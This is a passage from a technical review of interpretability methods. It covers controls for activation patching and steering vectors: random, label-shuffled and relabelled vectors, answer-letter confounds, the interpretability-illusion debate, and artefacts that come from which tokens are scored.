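| Salience alone | coffee | coffee |

The third drink matters because a patch that only made the model reject "coffee" should sometimes produce "juice".

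A related control leaves the item out of the target altogether. This helps distinguish Gur-Arieh and colleagues' direct pointer to "pie" from the donor's finished answer, since both predict the same output when "pie" is in the target. They changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word that did not occur in the target. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the original layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier patch therefore carried a pointer that works only if the word is in the target, while the later patch carried the word itself. The later result also rules out the possibility that the model never names foods that aren't in its list.

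### A specific request or a generic mark

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) changed the criterion a pointer matches rather than the item itself. They gave Llama-70B a list and then asked it, for example, to find the fruit. They patched only the queries of 79 attention heads from this run into a run that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The second list also contained a fruit, which the patched model ranked above the other items in 86.3% of cases. The rate was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit, and so no answer to copy. Patching 79 randomly chosen heads never had this effect.

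Next, they swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the target list, while leaving the words in place. The model now chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). So the patched queries carry something like "fruit", and the heads select whichever item has a matching key. The same heads found people of a requested profession in 83.6% of cases but rhyming words in only 4.1%, so the method has limits.

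The queries had almost no effect when the request came before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and mark the one that matches. To test for such a mark, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced every item's activations with activations from prompts that had the same list but different requests. Only one item's activations came from a prompt in which it was the right answer. The model chose that item, although neither the target's request nor the donor's had asked for it. This held when they patched the donor's last tokens in early to middle layers, before those tokens contained the donor's final decision.

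This mark is much closer to pure salience than the other signals in these experiments. It makes the model choose the marked item whether the original request was for a fruit or a vehicle. The same model therefore relies mainly on a specific request when the question follows the list, and on a generic mark when the question comes first. A patching result from one prompt order may not hold for the other.

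## Steering vectors compared with random, shuffled and relabelled versions

If a steering vector works through its content, it should do more than a random vector of the same size. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Steering towards pneumonia often seemed to improve the models' diagnoses, but in several conditions the result fell within or near the range that 20 random vectors produced. In one model, a vector that only meant "yes" did as well as the pneumonia vectors.

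### How a shift in scores can look like a better diagnosis

The test set contained 624 X-rays of children, 390 of them with pneumonia. For each X-ray, the researchers asked the model whether the patient had pneumonia and computed a score from how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No". A score above 0.5 counted as a diagnosis. They measured success by F1:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

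F1 is 1 when every diagnosis is right and 0 when the model finds none of the sick patients.

Each model received three vectors. The text vector came from 30 statements that a patient has pneumonia and 30 that the patient does not, and the image vector came from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones. The third, a control "yes" vector, came from 30 affirmative and 30 negative prompts, so it represented an answer rather than a disease. In MedGemma, the text vector raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, the image vector raised it to 0.859, and the "yes" vector raised it to 0.873.

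When the threshold is fixed, a steering vector can raise F1 without making the model any better at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.45 and 0.40 and two healthy ones 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses both sick patients, so F1 is 0. A vector that adds 0.15 to every score raises the sick patients to 0.60 and 0.55 and leaves the healthy ones below 0.5, so F1 becomes 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 without the vector would give the same F1.

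Farina and colleagues therefore chose the best threshold for each condition separately, using 100 other images. The F1 scores then looked like this:

| Model | No steering | Pneumonia text | Pneumonia images | "Yes" vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| CheXOne | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.807 |
| NV-Reason | 0.769 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |

MedGemma's large gains disappeared, and none of CheXOne's differences was reliable. Only NV-Reason still improved.

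At the fixed threshold, all three CheXOne vectors fell within or near the range of the random vectors, as did MedGemma's image and "yes" vectors. MedGemma's text vector clearly outperformed the random ones, but it did not improve diagnosis once the threshold was right. The comparison also favored the real vectors, because the researchers picked the best of 45 combinations of layer and strength for each of them, then used the same setting for the random ones.

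NV-Reason's gain is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Its unsteered score of 0.769 equals 780 / (780 + 234), the score a model would get by answering "yes" to every X-ray. Before steering, it gave very little probability to "Yes" or "No" as its next word. The image vector raised their combined probability to about 25% and the text vector raised it to 5%, so some of the improvement may come from getting the model to answer in the requested form. Even the "yes" vector produced a small reliable gain. The "yes" vector's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking without a threshold, was 0.886, compared with 0.864 for the image vector and 0.916 for the text vector. The evidence for carrying information about pneumonia is therefore strongest for the text vector, though nobody has checked whether random vectors would also raise NV-Reason's score after recalibration.

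### Steering towards an answer letter

Keeping a successful steering vector fixed while changing what the answer letters mean can test whether the vector promotes a judgement or just a letter, which a comparison with random vectors can't do. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used questions about social norms, in which the same behaviour can be taboo in one context and expected in another. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for an engineer but expected of a chef. Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to choose between A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

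The researchers built vectors for moving a judgement from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected. They always used the same letters, and took the activations from the last token before the answer. Then they tested the unchanged vectors with four answer formats:

| Format | Taboo | Normal | Expected | Standardized effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A | B | C | 4.94 |
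| Reversed | C | B | A | 0.00 |
| Direct | taboo | normal | expected | 5.49 |
| Opaque | dax | blicket | wug | 4.71 |

In the opaque format, the prompt first explains the invented words. To compute the standardized effect, the researchers measure how much steering raises the intended label's score relative to the label it steers away from, and subtract the same quantity for a random vector of equal length. They then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. An effect of 4.94 means that the average gain over the random vector is almost five standard deviations.

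The zero for reversed letters does not mean that steering stopped working. Suppose each vector just adds 1 to the score of the intended label's old letter and subtracts 1 from the other label's old letter:

| Vector | Effect on letters | Gain, original letters | Gain, reversed letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo to normal | B up, A down | +2 | +1 |
| Normal to expected | C up, B down | +2 | +1 |
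| Taboo to expected | C up, A down | +2 | −2 |

The reversed column averages zero, although every vector still moves the letters as before. A vector that followed only the meaning would have gained 2 in every row. In the experiment, 6 to 8 of the 12 combinations of model and vector had a positive effect after the reversal, close to the 8 that this simple account predicts. Steering still had an effect of 3.19 when measured on the old letters, compared with 4.63 before the reversal.

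The vectors also seem to carry some meaning. If they affected only the letters, giving each of the three labels a new letter should have turned the original gain of 4.63 into a loss of about 2.3. The two arrangements that changed all three letters produced losses of only 0.33 and 0.97.

The large effects for direct words and codewords also suggest that the vectors carry some meaning, but a vector could favour the word "expected" without representing a judgement that a behaviour is expected. Gao and colleagues built another vector from the label words alone, without any scenario, and it raised the direct-word score by 2.62, nearly as much as the original vectors' 2.85. The prompt defined the codewords in the same order as the original letters, so a signal for "the third option" could have contributed to the codeword effect.

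Steering also did not help the models distinguish contexts. They ranked the right context higher (for example, the chef above the engineer) 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points less often than with random vectors, depending on the format. Adding the same vector in both contexts can raise both scores without improving their order.

Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector. The researchers found the directions in which a small change to the activation most affects the letters' scores. The part along these directions made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder retained 1.0%. Averaging the vectors built under all six assignments of letters partly fixed the problem. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, and the gain with direct words rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

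The preference for letters did not appear in every test. Qwen followed the labels' meaning more than the letters in a larger version of the test, which also varied the order of the options. In a different dataset, where models rated actions as bad, ok or good, the four models together followed meaning under every rearrangement. That difference may be due to depth, because the researchers steered three of the models at earlier layers for this dataset. In the social-norm experiment, the letters had no advantage over meaning halfway through the network and their largest advantage three quarters of the way through.

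### A correctness vector that favors wrong answers

A vector's effect can also depend on the model's existing preferences. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector for correctness by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. They used it to steer Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. Steering gave more help to whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

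A vector that represented "choose the correct answer" would have favored the correct answer in both groups. This one seemed to favor whichever answer the model already found likely. The two kinds of vector would have similar effects on a test where the model is usually right, and comparison with random vectors would not distinguish them. Yu and colleagues showed the reversal in only one model. In a related result, they found that a "correct minus wrong" vector built only from questions on which a model preferred the wrong answer pointed roughly the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection. A projection that drops thousands of dimensions can exaggerate such an opposition.

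### A control that resembles the real vector

Random vectors are also a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular steering vector. A stricter control scrambles the labels, then builds a vector from the same examples by the same procedure. Eftekharizadeh also considers this stricter than using random directions that match the natural spread of activations, because it tests whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect.

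Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined a version of this control called sign randomization. As usual, the real vector is the average of the differences dᵢ between the positive and negative examples in n pairs. For the control, a coin toss εᵢ, worth +1 or −1, decides whether to reverse each difference:

v_control = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

The researchers tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, in Qwen3-14B. They scaled all vectors so that each changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector raised the desired answer's score by 4.23. The table compares it with three sets of 320 control vectors. The second set contains random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most.

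| Control vectors | Controls that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with it | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, in the main directions | 0 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Four controls outperformed the real vector, which gave a p-value of 0.016. This missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance, though it would have passed the more common 0.05. All four controls had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real vector, so they were close to copies of it. The vector also failed a separate requirement, against all three sets of controls, about the questions on which it worked worst.

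An extreme case shows how this happens. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same difference d, and the coin comes up heads 54 times and tails 46 times. The average is then 0.08d, which looks like almost nothing, but scaling it back to full strength restores d itself. With 46 heads, the result is −d. Real pairs vary, but they share enough for part of the target direction to survive. Luo and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the control's cosine with the real vector as

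A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the square root of the mean of the squares. For this vector A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the part along u and the total length shrink at the same rate. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92.

The more consistently the pairs agree, which is normally a sign of a good vector, the more the control resembles the real vector. If such a control outperforms the real vector, that is weak evidence that the real vector lacks specific content. Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value can still be valid, provided that reversing a pair would make no difference if the labels were irrelevant. However, the test doesn't compare the real vector with alternatives free of the target direction.

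Balancing the signs reduces the overlap. In a later experiment, the researchers reversed exactly eight of every 16 pairs, which cancels whatever the pairs share equally. In the extreme example above, the control would be zero. A vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test with this control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

None of these controls shows whether a vector against sycophancy makes a model more truthful or just more disagreeable. One experiment used 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. It tested two models with two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases. When the user was right, steering lowered the correct answer's score in three of them, as we would expect from a general tendency to contradict. The examples used to build the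 vectors may have encouraged this, since the desired answers began with "No" and the others with "Yes".

### A mean gain of 0.124 against almost zero

Raj reports the clearest evidence for specificity. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for avoiding shutdown. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The gain is how far steering moved that answer's probability in the intended direction. Across 109 settings, chosen on separate data, the mean gain was 12.4 percentage points.

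Each setting had 20 vectors of each of three kinds for comparison:

- Norm-matched vectors are random directions of the same length as the real vector.
- Label-shuffled vectors use the same coin tosses as sign randomization, then return to the real vector's length. They test whether the procedure works without consistent labels.
- Equal-disruption vectors are random directions scaled to change the model's next-token predictions as much as the real vector does, to within 10%. Raj measured this on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. They address the worry that a model may hardly react to a random vector of equal length.

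Every kind of control had a mean gain close to zero in every model, between −0.011 and 0.014. The table shows how often the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which is close to exceeding all 20.

| Model | Mean gain of real vector | Norm-matched | Equal disruption | Label-shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
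| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |

These percentages are more informative than the averages near zero. A shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the gains and losses of shuffled vectors tend to cancel even if each retains much of the real direction. Across all 109 settings, the real vector exceeded the norm-matched percentile 96% of the time but the label-shuffled percentile only 72% of the time. The overlap that Luo and colleagues measured would produce such a gap.

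Raj concludes that the effect depends on the learned direction but that this direction need not be the model's unique representation of the behaviour. In the sycophancy experiment on Qwen3-14B, control vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the learned vector produced 73% of its effect on average, although only 9% of their squared length lay along it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Adding random perpendicular directions to its vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment changed their effect by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. A vector that works may therefore only overlap with the direction that matters.

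### Why the studies disagree

The four main studies differ in what they asked and how they scored the answers:

| Study | Models | Task | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farina and colleagues | Three X-ray models | Diagnose pneumonia | F1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 | Judge social norms | Score of one label relative to another |
| Luo and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-14B | Resist sycophancy | Score of one answer relative to another |
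| Raj | Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Seven behaviours | Probability of one of two answers |

The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement, because Gao and colleagues' study and Raj's have three models in common. The answer format is a more likely reason. A push towards "Yes" always favours a diagnosis of pneumonia, and a push towards C always favours "expected" under the original letters. Raj scores the behaviour, whichever letter stands for it, so a constant push towards one letter should help on some questions and hurt on others. Raj also steered Llama and Mistral at 35 to 52% of the network's depth, where letters had little or no advantage in the social-norm experiment, while Gao and colleagues mainly steered at about 75%.

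Raj's controls may average zero partly because Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour. A disturbance that always moved the score the same way would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so the two would cancel. Random vectors in the sycophancy experiment had a mean effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's, so disturbance alone moved the score in one direction there.

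How well random vectors do can depend on the task. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that, with ordinary steering, random vectors gave modest gains on a test of harmful requests, a general knowledge test and a repetition task, but not on the other tasks. Even where a random vector has an effect, the real one may have a much larger effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction at the highest strength reduced a model's choice of social events in stories by 7.8 percentage points, while steering towards such events raised the rate by 33.9 points and steering away lowered it by 24.9. However, the experiment used only one random direction. Models can also differ on similar tests. Shih and colleagues found that function vectors were specific in Llama but not in Qwen.

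Specific effects on multiple-choice questions don't always carry over to free text. Raj had another model rate open-ended responses for three behaviours on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steering away | No steering | Steering towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. In Raj's test, hallucination rose by the same amount whether the vector pointed towards it or away from it, as it would under a general disturbance. Gao and colleagues also found that published refusal vectors strongly shifted multiple-choice answers towards refusal but did not increase refusals in text written by two Llama 2 models.

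## Which control rules out which explanation

The studies of emotions, injected concepts, attention heads and steering vectors used different controls, and no single control rules out every explanation. For example, random vectors test for disturbance, but they couldn't have shown that Gao and colleagues' steering vectors partly promoted answer letters.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists predictions for an experiment like the grief and rage one, in which the unpatched model mislabels some of the target texts.

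| Control | Content | Salience | Disturbance | Finished answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-category donor | Donor's label | Target's own label, more often than without the patch | No preference for the donor's label | Donor's label |
| Neutral donor | No gain, perhaps a shift to "neutral" | No gain | Same effect as an emotional donor | No gain, perhaps a shift to "neutral" |
| Same-answer donor | Answer changes to fit the donor's content | Same gain as with other donors | Same effect as other donors | Answer stays the same |
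| Norm-matched random direction | No effect | No effect | Same effect as the real patch | No effect |
| Natural-scale dose | Effect survives | Effect survives | Effect fades if it needed an unnatural size | Effect survives |
| Relabelled answers | Effect follows the meaning | Correct answer gains under any labelling | Effect ignores the meaning | Effect follows the old label |
| Positive control | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

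A cross-category donor, a same-answer donor and a neutral donor are together enough to identify the kind of signal a patch carries, if it carries only one kind.

In emotion labelling, the content and the answer are normally the same word, but a researcher can separate them with answer letters to create a same-answer donor. In the donor prompt, A stands for grief and B for rage, and the target prompt swaps the letters. A rage donor and a grief target then both have the answer B. The model should switch to A if the patch carries rage, and stay with B if it carries the finished answer.

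Limiting the added vector to a natural size doesn't rule out the explanation that it promotes a finished answer. Gao and colleagues added only 0.8 times the average difference between two sets of activations, which can't be longer than the typical difference between individual pairs, and the effect still followed the old letters.

All four explanations predict that a positive control succeeds, because it uses a different patch, one whose content the researcher already knows.

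### Which studies used which controls

| Study | Controls it used | Useful control it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeman, emotions | Cross-category donor | Neutral donor and random direction |
| Lederman and Mahowald, injected concepts | 821 different concepts | Random direction |
| Macar and colleagues, gates | 500 different concepts | Unrelated yes/no questions with patched gates |
| Quirke, attention heads | Cross-category and same-answer donors, random direction, positive controls | Positive control for a head that overrides an instruction |
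| Shih and colleagues, function vectors | Another task's vector, random direction, natural-scale dose, relabelled answers | More than one other task |
| Farina and colleagues, X-rays | Random directions and a "yes" vector | Random directions with the recalibrated threshold |
| Gao and colleagues, social norms | Random directions, natural-scale dose, relabelled answers | Free-text answers with the same vectors |

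Quirke's same-computation donors served the same purpose as a neutral donor and were a stricter control than random directions. But a neutral donor is a weak control if its activation is close to the target's, because the patch then changes the activation little and so disturbs the model little. The researcher should therefore check that neutral and emotional donors change the activation by similar amounts.

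### Every category as donor and as target

A fuller version of the emotion experiment would run each target text under the following conditions, always patching at the same layer and token:

- without a patch
- with a donor from each category, including the target's own
- with a neutral donor
- with a random direction as long as the change that a real donor makes

For each patched run, the researcher records whether the model gave the donor's label, the target's label or some other label. With Keeman's eight emotions and 96 keyword-free vignettes, this takes 96 × 11 = 1,056 runs per layer. Of these, 672 are cross-category patches, compared with 17 in the original comparison. Compute is not the obstacle, since Keeman ran the original experiments on a laptop.

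Here are invented results for 100 grief texts in an experiment with three emotions. The full design would also test 100 rage texts and 100 joy texts.

| Donor | "grief" | "rage" | "joy" | "neutral" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Grief | 78 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Rage | 56 | 31 | 5 | 8 |
| Joy | 58 | 15 | 19 | 8 |
| Neutral text | 45 | 11 | 5 | 39 |
| Random direction | 42 | 11 | 5 | 42 |

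A researcher who tried only grief donors would see correct answers rise from 40 to 78 and might conclude that the patch carries grief. The other two emotions show that much of the rise is generic:

| Donor | Donor's label | Target's label | Other | Content transfer | Generic gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rage | 31 | 56 | 13 | 31 − 10 = 21 | 56 − 40 = 16 |
| Joy | 19 | 58 | 23 | 19 − 5 = 14 | 58 − 40 = 18 |

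The average generic gain is 17 percentage points, but not all of it is due to emotional salience, since neutral donors also raise correct answers by 5 points. Subtracting their gain isolates salience:

salience gain = generic gain with emotional donors − generic gain with neutral donors = 17 − 5 = 12

The random direction accounts for 2 of the neutral donors' 5 points. The other 3 might come from something all the donor prompts share, such as the request for an emotion label. If neutral donors had made the model answer "neutral" more often, they would have lowered the number of correct answers, and the subtraction would have exaggerated salience. There is no sign of that, since "neutral" answers fell from 45 to 39.

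The estimate of content transfer needs a similar correction. Joy donors raised the number of "rage" answers from 10 to 15, although they contain no rage, presumably because "rage" was already the second most likely emotion for some of these texts. Comparing the two donors removes this effect. The model answered "rage" 31 times with rage donors and 15 times with joy donors, a difference of 16 rather than 31 − 10 = 21. For "joy", the difference is 19 − 5 = 14. The patch in this example therefore carries salience along with either specific content or a finished answer.

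### When one signal hides the other

A patch can carry salience and still have a generic gain of zero, because specific content turns some of the newly emotional answers into the donor's label. The scores of all the labels can reveal this, especially that of a label which fits neither text. In another invented example, a rage patch changes the scores for a grief text as follows:

| | neutral | grief | rage | joy | Answer |
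| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | neutral |
| Rage patch | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | rage |

The patch added 0.6 to every emotion, including "joy" and "grief", and a further 0.5 to "rage". The answer alone would suggest that it transferred only rage. The rise in "joy" shows the general increase because joy describes neither the donor nor the target. The design needs at least three categories to include such a label.

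### Ways to spoil the comparison

If the donor and target categories are too similar, a property they share could look like general salience. A patch from rage to grief, for example, might carry only unpleasantness. Joy donors test for this, because they shouldn't help if unpleasantness is the cause. In the invented results, joy donors helped slightly more than rage donors. With closer pairs, such as terror and vigilance, the model may also give a neighbouring label that counts as "other", so a study should publish the full table of donors, targets and answers.

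Patches at late layers can raise content transfer just by carrying the finished answer, which the swapped answer letters described above can detect.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can also make a patch look more effective than it is. A patch that succeeds half the time at every layer has a 3.5% chance of succeeding on at least seven of eight pairs of texts at any given layer. But if a model has 32 layers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one layer reaches seven is 68%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the bias. Shih and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer and strength on separate prompts. Gao and colleagues set both before they tested any answer format.

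Ceiling effects limit generic gain. If the unpatched model is right 95% of the time, no patch can add more than 5 percentage points. Keeping only the texts the model gets wrong creates the opposite problem, since accuracy starts at zero and even random changes can only raise it. The random-direction control must therefore use the same targets as the real donors.

Even 100 texts may be too few. If we treat all the runs in the invented example as independent, the salience gain of 12 points has a margin of error of about 12 points. Using all 300 texts reduces the margin to about 7. Comparing the conditions text by text can reduce it further, because some texts are hard under every condition. Keeman enlarged the vignette set partly because four vignettes for each combination of emotion and situation were too few for finer comparisons.

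### A specific effect through a route the model doesn't use

A patch can pass all these tests and still mislead. It may carry specific content, but affect the output through a route that is inactive when the model runs normally. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation:

h′ = h_target + [(h_donor − h_target) · v] v

Here v has length 1, and the patch copies the donor's value along v while leaving everything perpendicular to v alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

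h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first neuron tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the input on. Now let the target input be 1 and the donor input 5:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
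| Target with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Target patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching the first or second neuron alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their combined direction spreads the difference in the first neuron over both of them, which switches on the second. The output is then the donor's 5, as if the researcher had patched the third neuron. A cross-category donor can't reveal the problem, because the output does depend on the donor's value.

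Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They looked for the signal the model uses to determine which of the two names to avoid. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. They applied it to the residual stream and to the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on its output. In the table, a 100% reduction means that the model no longer favours the right name on average.

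| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Wrong name preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained MLP direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, as we would expect if that part was activating another, dormant part. A corresponding test on the residual-stream direction left most of its effect, which was still 127.5%.

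### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such results an *interpretability illusion*. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label and regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They argue that plainly genuine directions would also fail the test for illusions. In the three-neuron network, they took the third neuron's direction and removed the part that can't affect the output. The remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), kept only 20% of the effect, so the third neuron would fail the test even though it is the only one that carries the input.

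This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1 and patch along that direction. The patch then gives an output of 5, so the third neuron keeps its full effect and passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but say, apparently mistakenly, that it would make the neuron look worse.

The test still doesn't work in this network. With rescaling, the misleading direction also keeps its full effect, because only one direction can change the output of a single-output network. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, the MLP has many directions that affect its output, so the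 test can distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The trained MLP direction made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a large percentage reduction can be a trivial change. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so three that each remove half of the preference could together reverse the answer.

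Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may produce a direction that only returns the donor's answer, which is the answer reading again. Training on many facts and testing on others would address this objection.

The two groups disagree more about what to call an "illusion" than about how GPT-2 works. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the MLP holds hardly any information about the names' positions, while a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases. Both sets of results suggest that the model normally carries this information in the residual stream rather than in that MLP.

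### Comparing a part with the whole

The MLP result looked suspicious because one direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general test. They show that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts together must move the output in the opposite direction.

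In a two-dimensional example, the donor differs from the target by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit in either dimension. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because it also moves the activation in the second dimension, where the donor and target don't differ. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the difference more cleanly.

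Training tends to find such directions. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding higher confidence in the donor's answer, even after the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 places in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. For example, they changed the opinion in a movie review read by Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured effects as a share of the effect of replacing the entire review. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole activation had an effect of 0.09, while patching the trained direction had an effect of 0.86.

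Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

At 4,300 places, patching the trained direction changed the output, but patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small (median 0.04). Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the total effect, so these patches often work by making later tokens attend to a place they normally wouldn't. A map of successful patches could therefore include places that the model doesn't use for the task.

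Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside that of any trained direction. This comparison is limited because it measures only the size of an effect. It would miss the misleading direction in the three-neuron network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole activation, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that it is genuine.

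The problem affects some patching studies more than others. Keeman copied whole activations, so no trained direction could have a larger effect than the whole activation. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, patching along an untrained difference of averages produced 88% of the whole activation's effect. They didn't test steering, which adds a vector of any chosen length. Shih and colleagues compared their scratchpad edits with replacing the whole activation, and found that the replacement had no stronger effect than the edit in 16 directions. They also traced the route of the edit's effect in the quaternion task, where blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of it.

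### When the choice of scored tokens creates the effect

A real change in a model's output can mislead if the average change depends on which answers the test requires. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found such a case in an experiment that disturbed layers instead of patching between donors. They moved each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average, in either the first or the last third of the network. They then measured how much this reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the token three places ahead in encyclopedia articles and in solutions to school maths problems.

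Their measure compares the two kinds of text and the two groups of layers:

(early damage on maths − early damage on articles) − (late damage on maths − late damage on articles)

A positive result suggests that early layers matter especially for maths. In Qwen2.5-7B it was +0.025, and it was also positive in four other models. But the type of token that the model had to predict made a large difference:

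| Tokens scored in Qwen2.5-7B | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All | +0.025 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 |
| Everything except whitespace | −0.025 |

Whitespace made up 8.1% of the scored tokens in the maths solutions and 2.5% in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made a single space the model's top prediction at 70 to 91% of positions in the maths solutions, depending on the model, and raised accuracy on whitespace there from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This made the late disturbance appear to help with maths and the early disturbance look worse by comparison, so the result is not evidence about mathematical reasoning.

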